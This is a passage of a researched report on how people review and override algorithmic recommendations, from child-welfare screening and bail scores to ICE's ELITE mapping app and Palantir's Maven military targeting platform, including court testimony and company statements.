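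Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw miscalculated scores, though most of the errors were small. The researchers later recalculated the scores with correct data and compared both versions with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, all of which workers had been free to decide for themselves.

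The workers took the tool into account. They still sent about 45 per cent of reports for investigation, probably because the county had no capacity for more, but they chose different ones. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the correct score, the share sent for investigation rose from 58 per cent before the tool was introduced to 71 per cent afterwards.

The call workers also overrode the tool at times. They sent for investigation only 66 per cent of the cases it labelled mandatory, even though they had to ask a supervisor before closing one. The share was 57 per cent for cases labelled mandatory only because of the fault. They were better still at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. Social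 workers who then visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The call workers had evidently found children whose risk the tool had understated.

This is among the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes, but the call workers' success was uneven. More than half of the wrongly labelled families were still investigated, and the researchers saw no comparably clear correction of scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Human review therefore protected families with wrongly high scores less than it protected children with wrongly low ones. A score also counted as "wrong" only if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct data, so a child with a correct score of 19 could still be safe.

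The workers may have formed a view from the telephone call, as they had done for years, and given the score some weight when the call left them unsure, rather than checking the tool. That would produce the same pattern of corrections without anyone noticing a fault. The difference matters little to the families, but an agency that wants to repeat the success would then need workers who can reach a judgment without the score.

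De-Arteaga and colleagues identify two conditions that probably helped. The workers could still hear the call and open the original records, which included the correct versions of data that were wrong in the tool. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers don't know whether staff hired later would do as well. The tool displayed a score without reasons. An explanation might have revealed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from looking at the records themselves.

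Mary Okafor's reviewer may be as conscientious as the workers in Allegheny County but, unlike them, has no telephone call to listen to. The proposal, preview and decision log that the reviewer sees all draw on the same false merge.

### Judges who override

American judges who decide on bail often receive a recommendation based on a statistical risk score. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime if released before trial.

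Whether a judge sees a prediction or a recommendation affects the decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. In an earlier study of bail in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, Albright found that the gap between black and white defendants widened after judges began to use a risk tool. This was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and partly because judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was black.

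That second reason resembles selective adherence, though field data can't show what the judges believed. It also shows how a tool that applies the same rules to two groups can still widen the difference between them, because officials choose when to depart from it.

Judges may have aims that the algorithm was not built to serve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Stevenson and Doleac studied risk scores in criminal sentencing in Virginia, where the state wanted to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. Judges responded to the scores, but imprisonment and reoffending did not fall noticeably overall. Young defendants tend to receive high risk scores because young people reoffend more, yet judges often departed from the scores to give them shorter sentences. These departures would be mistakes if the only aim were to predict crime, but a judge may also think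 that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most demanding test of overrides. It uses data on bail decisions in an American city, starting in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice, researchers can later see whether that person offended, but if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, they can't know what that person would have done. A simple count of failures would therefore make stricter judges look better. The researchers developed a statistical method to estimate how accurate each judge's overrides were despite the missing outcomes.

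Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose which cases to override no better than at random. These judges were experienced professionals who had the defendant's file in front of them and were making a decision central to their job.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, so *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* shows that some people can improve on it. But a rule that "a judge must decide" applies to all judges, and a court that wanted to rely on the best tenth would first have to identify them. The results also come from one city and one kind of decision, where a fairly simple model predicts a single outcome over the following months. Compared with these judges, an intelligence analyst who overrides a suggested link between two people may know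 far more that the software doesn't, or may do no better.

### Do the two together beat the better one alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did it together. Most of the systems predated today's language models. The participants included doctors, students and people who do small online tasks for pay.

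The researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g* to compare tests as different as diagnosing an illness and spotting a fake review. The measure is the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation (roughly, how much individual results typically vary), with a correction for small samples. If people alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.64 means that people with AI average 66.4.

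People did better with AI than without it. On average, however, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

The average covers two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI at the task, working together beat both of them alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a single research team that used the same design for different tasks:

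| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust their own judgement. Someone who can identify birds will notice when the AI has confused two species, but someone who can't tell a fake hotel review from a real one has no way of knowing which of the AI's verdicts to reject. In the hotel task, people overturned more right verdicts than wrong ones, so people and the AI together made four more errors per 100 than the AI alone.

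The comparison is uncomfortable for a benefits agency, because judging from a file whether a claimant is lying is probably more like the hotel review task than the bird task. Checking whether two address records belong to the same person may be closer to the bird task.

Both the experiments and the tools have since changed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The results were similar. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself.

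In the 2024 results, when people outperformed the AI, the two together did clearly better than people alone. In the 2026 data, the combination beat people alone by a wide margin only when the AI was the stronger partner. A skilled analyst may therefore gain less from a language model than the earlier experiments suggested.

AI agents found the papers behind the new figures, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each step, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread designs. The figures also come only from peer-reviewed papers, and because review takes time, many of the models tested will be older than those in use in 2026. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments, on different kinds of AI, led to the same answer to the main question.

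### What follows for the vendor's claim

These experiments provide good evidence for vendors' claim that their software makes analysts better. Their other claim, that an analyst adds what the machine lacks, is not generally true. It held for call workers who had independent information, for one bail judge in ten, and for people who had more knowledge of birds than the AI. All of them had knowledge that the system lacked and used it in the right cases.

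Agencies shouldn't necessarily remove people wherever the machine scores higher, because they often can't tell in advance whether a person or the machine will do better at a particular task, and the answer may change when fraudsters change their methods. Where the law or a sense of responsibility requires a human decision, the useful comparison is between officials with the platform and officials without it. In the experiments, people made better decisions with the platform than without it.

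The researchers mostly tested a different way of working from the one Kift and Licklider had in mind. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer to the whole problem and a person then made the final choice. This exactly describes a reviewer with a queue of proposals, but poorly describes an analyst who uses a search tool to collect documents and then thinks about them. Only three of the experiments divided the task in advance, so that the AI did one part and the person another. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but too uncertain to rule out chance. In the 2026 analysis, too, results were better where people and AI divided the work, although the researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

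The older form of augmentation, in which software fetches and matches records and a person does the reasoning, has some tentative support, but few experiments have tested it. The disappointing results come from the newer form, in which a person approves or rejects a finished recommendation.

### Time, blame and missing information

Even diligent officials can follow bad advice when they lack time or information. Reviewing earlier research, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that complex tasks and time pressure both increase reliance on automated advice. In the aircraft survey, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often at the harder level, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the survey can't separate the effects of haste and missing information. In an office the two usually go together. A reviewer with 108 seconds for each proposal has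 no time to find the information that would justify an override.

A heavy workload can also make staff follow the output more often, even without a set time limit. If accepting a proposal takes one click while rejecting it requires a telephone call, a note and a supervisor's approval, staff with a long queue will reject fewer proposals. But extra steps do not stop people who have a reason to disagree and the time to act on it. Call workers in Allegheny County closed about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, each time with a supervisor's approval.

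A reliable system can also make people less watchful. A 2016 review of automation research by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A caseworker who has checked 200 correct proposals in a row has reasonably learned that checking rarely finds a mistake, and so gives the next proposal less attention, even if it is wrong.

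Fear of blame can lead officials to follow the system or to depart from it. A bail judge may face press coverage for releasing someone who then commits a murder, but not for jailing someone who would have harmed no one. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation reduces the risk of releasing a defendant, because the judge can point to it if something goes wrong. The recommendation therefore changes the judge's incentives as well as the judge's information. An official who privately disagrees with a fraud score may likewise find it safer to follow it, because following the system is easier to defend than acting on a hunch.

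De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias, and they suggest that this could matter for elected judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested whether public scrutiny makes judges more careful by studying those who faced a competitive election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they returned to their usual practice. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little, so the extra detentions improved public safety very little.

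The two findings are compatible if people respond to what their audience can see. Someone who has to explain each step to a colleague will probably look more closely at the evidence. A judge whose voters hear only about released defendants who reoffend has a reason to detain more defendants, regardless of the evidence.

Explaining a recommendation might help officials who lack information, but the research conflicts. Explanations from the AI made no measurable difference in the 2024 analysis, while in the 2026 analysis people improved more when it gave them. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations which are too simple or too hard to follow can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. These findings may all be true, since an explanation makes good advice more convincing and may do the same for bad advice. A fluent decision log about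 Mary Okafor's undeclared wages would persuade most people, and a language model's mistakes tend to be plausible rather than obvious.

### From experiments to intelligence platforms

Few of these results come from systems like Gotham. The cockpit, bail and child-welfare studies concern instruments or scores that address one question at a time, and the aircraft surveys used a hypothetical teammate. By contrast, an intelligence analyst may spend a week on a single network of people, working with search results, maps, link graphs and machine-written summaries, with no agreed list of possible answers.

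Analysts may do better than the people in the experiments because they are specialists, usually have more than ten seconds, and can often open the record behind a link. Kahn and colleagues found that people with relevant training did better, in what they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Bail judges eventually learn whether a released defendant came back to court, and most of them still overrode the algorithm no better than at random. An analyst who rejects a suggested link may never learn whether the two men knew each other, and so has less chance to improve. Adversaries may also plant false information. On a platform, the same faulty merge can affect the search result, the map and the summary, so that the analyst sees what appear to be three pieces of evidence that agree. An experiment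 with one recommendation per case can't capture that effect.

Military accidents have involved both too much and too little trust in automated systems. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths after an error in identifying aircraft. The crews' established practice was to rely on the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues point to the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it displayed. A commander who knew of only one of these cases could draw the opposite lesson from a commander who knew only of the other about how much crews should question the machine.

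Researchers could settle the question for a particular platform if they had a record of its recommendations, what staff did with each one, and what later turned out to be true. An agency that took Palantir's advice to record decisions and their results would already have much of this. It could work out whether its analysts resembled Brandt or Costa, at least for the leads that somebody followed up. Intelligence agencies, armies and police forces publish very few such records, so outsiders have to infer how analysts behave from studies of judges, call workers and students, and from what comes to light about particular operations.

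## Who decides what in United States immigration enforcement?

On 30 October 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, detained a woman in Woodburn, Oregon. Court papers call her M-J-M-A-. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, ICE took her to a detention centre in Washington State the same day, and her lawyers immediately challenged the arrest. The judge ordered the officers involved to testify, so there is sworn evidence about how ICE uses ELITE, a Palantir app, to decide where to look for people.

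### The map and the dossiers

ELITE stands for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. It became public in January 2026 through *‘ELITE’*, an article by the American technology news site 404 Media. The site had obtained the app's user guide and published a version of it later that month in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

An officer who opens ELITE sees a map of people whom ICE might deport. The officer can narrow the selection with filters called "Bios & IDs", "Criminality", "Location" and "Operations". According to Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, the officer can also select several people at once by drawing a shape on the map. Each person has a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth and Alien Number, which identifies an immigration file. The dossier gives a current address and a "confidence score" from 0 to 100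 for that address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

The stages from the benefits example apply here too, but an officer makes two selections, first of a place and then of a person.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Addresses and other records arrive from several departments | Software |
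| Analysing it | The app brings together each person's records, scores the address and marks it on the map | Software |
| Selecting a place | An officer sets filters, looks for clusters and draws a shape | Officer, using the map |
| Selecting a person | An officer opens a dossier, or approaches someone in the street | Officer, with or without the app |
| Carrying it out | A team makes the arrest | Officers |

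Software does nearly all the work in the first two rows and none in the last. ELITE can't arrest anyone, so by the usual definition it is decision support. But an officer who draws a shape around 60 pins on the map has selected 60 people, possibly without reading any of their dossiers. If a supervisor has to approve the selection but looks only at the same map and scores, the supervisor has nothing to check them against.

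### What an officer can learn from a score

The confidence score is about an address, and it may give an officer a reason to try one address before another. It is not evidence that the person in the dossier is deportable, dangerous or likely to flee, and it can't help an officer tell whether someone leaving the building is that person.

The score is hard to interpret even as a statement about addresses. A score of 80 means an 80% probability only if about 80 of every 100 addresses with that score are correct, and finding that out requires visiting or otherwise checking many of them. Neither ICE nor Palantir appears to have published such a check or any other accuracy figure for ELITE. The closest thing to one is testimony in the Oregon case, highlighted by the judge, that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes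 under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. This was an officer's impression, and "not accurate" could refer to wrong addresses, wrong people or wrong immigration details.

Inaccurate addresses matter less to a team choosing where to make arrests than to one looking for a particular person. Suppose a team can go either to a house with one pin and a score of 90, or to an apartment complex with 40 pins, each with a score of 30. If each score is the true percentage chance that the person lives there, then on average 0.9 listed people would live at the house and 12 at the complex. The complex is a much better place to make arrests, even though about 28 of its 40 listed addresses would be wrong.

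The team's orders can make the complex even more attractive. One ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A team would have to visit about nine houses like the first to find eight listed people, but it might be able to make all eight arrests at the complex.

But if 200 people live in the complex, the officers arrive knowing that perhaps 12 of them are on the list, without knowing which 12. The map doesn't show this, so they have to identify people another way, such as by number plate or face.

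### From a map to an arrest

An officer in ICE's Fugitive Operations Unit, identified in court records only as JB, described the ELITE app at a hearing on 2 December 2025. He was a witness for the government, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. In the transcript, quoted in 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, he called ELITE "basically a map of the United States" and compared it to Google Maps. He testified that officers would go to "a more dense population" and would not go to a house with a single pin if the likelihood of the person living there was about 10 per cent.

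JB was therefore describing the comparison between the house and the complex. He treated the score as a percentage and used it with the number of pins to choose a location.

The pins cover a broad group. In an opinion of 27 February 2026, described by Biometric Update, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that the app plotted people with an "immigration nexus". According to the testimony, this could mean no more than some earlier contact with the immigration authorities. On that definition, the map may include someone who immigrated lawfully and later became a citizen, but omit someone who crossed the border unseen and has never dealt with an official. A dense cluster therefore shows where people with immigration records live, whether or not ICE may lawfully deport them.

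In Woodburn, the team went to an apartment complex after receiving "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office. In a group chat, one officer called the place "target rich". According to Biometric Update's account of the opinion, the phrase referred to several parked vehicles whose owners had a criminal or immigration nexus, though Particle.news presents it as a description of what officers looked for in ELITE. JB's own explanation is strong evidence that officers use ELITE to choose areas, but it is less certain how much the app contributed to the choice of this complex.

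Officers then read out number plates at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. They saw a man get into a white van, and the database linked the van to somebody on a target list. The team followed the van without confirming that the driver was its owner. During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app. It returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned somebody else.

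People, not software, chose the complex, picked each plate, and decided to follow the van. But each of them relied on a lead from someone else or from a system, and none of them first established who the people in front of them were. When they followed the van, they treated the owner linked to its plate as the driver.

Under American immigration law, an officer needs more than a lead to arrest someone without a warrant. The officer must have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. Judge Kasubhai found that ICE had probably been making arrests in Oregon without assessing whether each person was likely to escape. He described officers "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived, and he dismissed their later suggestions of smuggling or trafficking as unfounded and pretextual.

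Judge Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop making warrantless arrests in Oregon unless the arresting officer had first judged that the particular person was likely to escape, and to report on such arrests every 30 days. Government lawyers had argued that ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, had already told officers in a January memo to make and document this judgment, but Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what officers had been doing. The government appealed in April. On 2 November 2026, Kasubhai ruled that the government had "consistently failed" to follow his order, according to Habeas Dockets.

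The order puts the decision to arrest with the officer at the scene, as the law requires, but it doesn't restrict how ICE chooses where to send officers. An officer could comply fully by conscientiously assessing each person's likelihood of escape, even in a neighbourhood that ICE picked because the map showed many pins there.

### Palantir's letter

A week after the opinion, Palantir (2026) gave a much narrower account of ELITE. In a letter of 6 March to Cindy Cohn, the head of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the company wrote that the tool shows the likely addresses of "specific individuals", such as those with final orders of removal or serious criminal charges. Palantir said the tool's purpose is to find known foreign nationals who meet the criteria for removal. It added that the tool is not meant for "mass prioritization" of places where many people might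 be detained, quoting and rejecting 404 Media's description from January.

Palantir also wrote that its part in the tool "centers on data integration", which allows ICE to combine sources it can already access. According to the company, officers need some of these data to check whether they may remove a person, since a court may have halted the removal or the person's immigration status may rule it out. This is a fair argument for integration, because an officer who sees a court order in the dossier might avoid arresting someone he would have arrested if he had only a list of names.

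In the letter, Palantir denies that it is building a master database across federal departments or a database of protesters. It also says it has no contract with Customs and Border Protection, a separate agency. It acknowledges that officials can misuse any software, but says its "indelible" audit log can be used to investigate misuse.

EFF replied that the testimony and the user guide contradict this account. It cited a guide for "Special Operations" that instructs officers to turn off filters to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". It also objected that Palantir named no legal basis for using Medicaid data this way. EFF was concerned that an officer can search many databases through one screen, which for the officer may be much like searching one central database. It had never claimed that Palantir was building such a database.

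EFF is a party to this argument and has also supported a lawsuit against ICE's use of Medicaid data, though it did accept Palantir's correction about Customs and Border Protection. Its quotation from the guide is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it depends on whom ICE put in the dataset. Displaying "all targets" would be consistent with Palantir's description if the dataset contained only people with final removal orders, but not if it included everyone with an immigration nexus.

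EFF also cites reporting that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people who had neither a criminal history nor a removal order. These people do not match those Palantir describes. The figure shows how ICE makes many of its arrests, but not how often ELITE was involved.

### Purpose and use

Palantir's letter describes what ELITE "is used for" as well as its purpose, and JB, a sworn officer, has given different evidence about its use. If the letter had described only the purpose, Palantir and its critics could both be right, because an agency might use a tool to find crowds even if it was built to find individuals. Palantir could answer that the officers in Oregon misused ELITE, but it doesn't make that claim in the letter.

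The app's design offers some clues to its purpose. An officer looking for one named man needs only a search box and an address. A map on which an officer can draw around a cluster is more useful for choosing places. Such a map also has an innocent use, since a team with 30 removal orders to carry out will want to visit nearby addresses on the same day. But it works equally well for making the choice JB described, and Palantir could have foreseen that use.

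ICE's own requirements are better evidence. In April 2025, the agency ordered a prototype of the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS, from Palantir for about $30 million. It did so by expanding its contract for Palantir's case management system, which it had used since 2014. The purchase notice, quoted in Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025), a published exchange of letters with the company, asks for three capabilities:

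1. "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization", which includes streamlining "selection and apprehension operations" according to ICE's priorities. The notice mentions members of transnational criminal organisations, violent criminals and people who overstay their visas.
2. Tracking, in nearly real time, of people who leave the country by themselves.
3. Management of the whole process "from identification to removal", so that deportations take less time and money.

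Beyond providing a map, ImmigrationOS is meant to link the selection of a person to every later step, up to the flight out of the country. Palantir describes ELITE as part of its recent pilot project with ICE, while IBTimes UK reports a separate $29.9 million contract for ELITE that began in September 2025. Either way, ICE had asked Palantir to help select people. "Data integration" accurately describes much of the engineering, but not what ICE wanted the data for. The user guide, as quoted by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, describes the system as one for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets through advanced analytics".

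Naming visa overstays as a priority also widens the group well beyond the examples in Palantir's letter. A student whose visa expired last month may well meet ICE's criteria for removal without a removal order or a criminal charge.

### Did the software shape the choice of neighbourhood?

JB's evidence indicates that ELITE affected where the team went. He gave two reasons for preferring one place to another, the density of people and the likelihood that they live there, and ELITE supplied both. By his reasoning, the team would have gone somewhere else if the pins had been in different places.

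A serious objection is that ICE might have gone to Woodburn even without ELITE. Kasubhai found that officers targeted Woodburn and similar communities because large numbers of agricultural workers lived there, which officers could have learned from anyone who knows the area. In that case, ELITE may only have helped them pick a building, or made them more confident in a choice they had already made, much as in selective adherence.

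Both accounts can be partly true, and how much of each is true matters legally. The map could well meet the White House memorandum's "principal basis" test for the choice of location. It is debatable whether that choice significantly affects anyone's rights, because being near a raid is not the same as being arrested. But residents of the chosen complex face number plate checks, face scans and a risk of wrongful arrest that people in the next town do not. An arrest has its own legal test, which ICE often failed in Oregon, but no comparable test applied to ICE's choice of building.

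Unlike the benefits agency's cutoff, which selected individual claims, ELITE's clusters bring officers into contact with people who aren't on any list. An error in the map can therefore affect neighbours, passengers and visitors the app made no prediction about.

### Whose responsibility?

Palantir has argued that such choices belong to the government. When Amnesty International wrote to it about ImmigrationOS in July 2025, the company answered that it was not "an oversight authority entrusted with scrutinizing or questioning executive branch actors". It described itself as a law-abiding contractor and argued that withdrawing from contentious work does not lead to better outcomes.

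Amnesty International replied in August 2025, before ELITE was publicly known and before the letter of March 2026. It agreed that a company shouldn't set government policy, but said Palantir must make sure that its products don't contribute to abuses and should end the relationship if it can't. Amnesty asked what safeguards the company had put in its contracts. It also dropped an earlier claim, which Palantir had disputed, that ImmigrationOS could monitor social media. Outsiders who have to rely on purchase notices and press reports can evidently get such systems wrong.

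Palantir once turned down a customer partly because of how that customer might act, which weakens its argument that its customers' conduct is outside its responsibility. In 2020, it told Amnesty that it had deliberately declined contracts with Enforcement and Removal Operations, the part of ICE that carries out deportations, partly because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement inside the U.S." It had worked only with the agency's criminal investigators. In 2025, it confirmed that its expanded work directly served the deportation branch. Palantir may have good reasons for the change, such as a belief that its software makes enforcement more accurate, but it would then need to show that the software has done so.

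### Records that could settle the dispute

Palantir's audit logs should contain much of the answer. If they are as complete as the company claims, they show which areas officers searched before the Woodburn operation, which filters they used, and how many dossiers they opened. ICE could compare those searches with the places its teams then visited. EFF asked Palantir which reports of misuse the company had received and how it had responded, but Palantir gave no specific examples.

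The Oregon court has had trouble obtaining ordinary records. In September 2026, Judge Kasubhai authorised questioning about "missing data from Agent JB" and any attempts to recover it, according to Habeas Dockets. The court's entry does not make clear what the data were, and they may be unrelated to ELITE. Kasubhai also ordered the government to hand over documents that it had withheld or blacked out, saying this protected law enforcement.

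Members of Congress also asked questions in an April 2026 letter (Office of Rep. Goldman, 2026), which cites JB's testimony and a February Senate hearing. At the hearing, Lyons was asked about databases that could include addresses, number plates or face recognition data, and answered that "we don't have a database". He may have understood the question narrowly, but his answer, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with officers having checked number plates against a database.

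Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE and the Department of Homeland Security for records under the Freedom of Information Act. According to 404 Media, the group wants the Palantir contracts, the agreements under which other agencies share data, training material for ImmigrationOS, and unredacted messages between ICE and Palantir. The messages could show whether ICE and Palantir had discussed using the map to choose neighbourhoods before officers in Oregon used it that way.

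## Who decides what in military targeting?

ELITE can show officers where to look, but the officers have to make the arrest. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the American military, covers more of the process. On one screen, a user can find a possible target, choose an aircraft to attack it, order the strike and watch the result.

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and its early work was on software to examine drone footage so that people didn't have to watch all of it. Google was a partner at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The military says little about how it uses the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir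 documents.

### From a yellow box to a strike

Suppose an operator is searching for mobile missile launchers. The platform puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

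The first person to act is an analyst, when a box appears on an image. The analyst looks at the image, compares it with other sources if there is time, and accepts or rejects the software's label. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how little effort this takes in a public demonstration in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him describing the step as "left click, right click, left click".

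Next, the operator chooses how to attack. The platform ranks the available aircraft and other weapons, and the operator can compare their distance, time to strike and fuel. Somebody with the necessary authority must then approve the strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a version of the software that sends the request for approval through the chain of command. After approval, the operator can order the strike from the same screen.

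The analyst sees an image with a box drawn on it, the operator sees a ranked list of weapons, and the commander sees a request that combines the two. Public accounts do not make clear how much of the original evidence the commander reads, or whether the request includes any reasons against the strike.

Palantir has since added language models, which can answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official told Manson that the language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

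Like the benefits agency's list of 400 claims, the yellow boxes influence what people examine. In a 2019 strike in Barisha, Syria, Maven flagged a vehicle that nobody watching had noticed, and the commander on the ground then ordered the attack. The Intercept reported the case, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter that follows Palantir. The commander decided to attack, but might never have faced that decision without the flag.

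### A permanent place in the budget

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is an approved purchase with its own place in the defence budget, so its funding is more secure than an experiment's. Feinberg moved oversight to Stanley's office and put the Army in charge of future contracts. He wanted to make "AI-enabled decision-making" the "cornerstone of our strategy", according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

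Maven was already widely used. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In October 2026, the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Feinberg also wrote that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". The same year, however, the Pentagon proposed cutting its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

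### What Palantir told the BBC and Janes

In March 2026 Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision". He called the system a support tool and said people should not see it as automated targeting. He qualified this by adding, "That's the current set-up." When the BBC asked what would happen if commanders under time pressure had their officers rubber-stamp the output, Mosley replied that this was "a question for our military customers", according to the interview text republished by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.

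Two months later, Palantir's representatives told the defence publication Janes that those customers could go further. According to Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, the company's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, said that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to the extent that a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. Janes understood from its conversations that once an operator approves a target, the software can make the entire connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

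Another representative described a strike in which the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a military data network, and the pilot only needs to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

Mosley's and Scully's statements are compatible. Mosley described how customers use the software now, and Scully described what they could choose, much as an agency using Automate can choose between proposals and automatic execution. But Mosley's phrase would cover both an officer who has studied a building for a week and a pilot who received its coordinates a minute ago.

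Anthropic, a Palantir supplier whose Claude models power the system's language features, refused to drop contract terms that restricted the models' use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging that label in court. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). If suppliers can't set limits, the law and the military's own rules determine how far it automates targeting.

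### What can the last person add?

The pilot in the Janes example can still prevent some mistakes. A pilot who can see the target might notice that a bus has stopped beside it since the request went out. The pilot might also notice that the coordinates fall in a lake, which would suggest that someone mistyped them. The pilot may be the only person able to notice such things in time, and can refuse to fire.

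A pilot sent to strike a building can't easily find out whether it still houses a military headquarters, because the evidence is in intelligence files that the pilot probably hasn't read and couldn't study while flying. Nor can the pilot tell whether the software passed over a more important target, or whether waiting until night would have spared the people next door. The pilot decides only whether to carry out this strike now. If nobody has examined the evidence about the building beforehand, no person has really decided that it is a target.

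Somebody may well have done so in the Janes example, since the trials included a soldier who approved the target. It then matters what the soldier could see. A small picture on a phone may be enough to recognise a tank, but it won't show that the crew surrendered an hour earlier.

### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

The best-known evidence on staffing comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed people involved between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The corps was working with practice targets, and the comparison measures efficiency,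 not how often either group was right.

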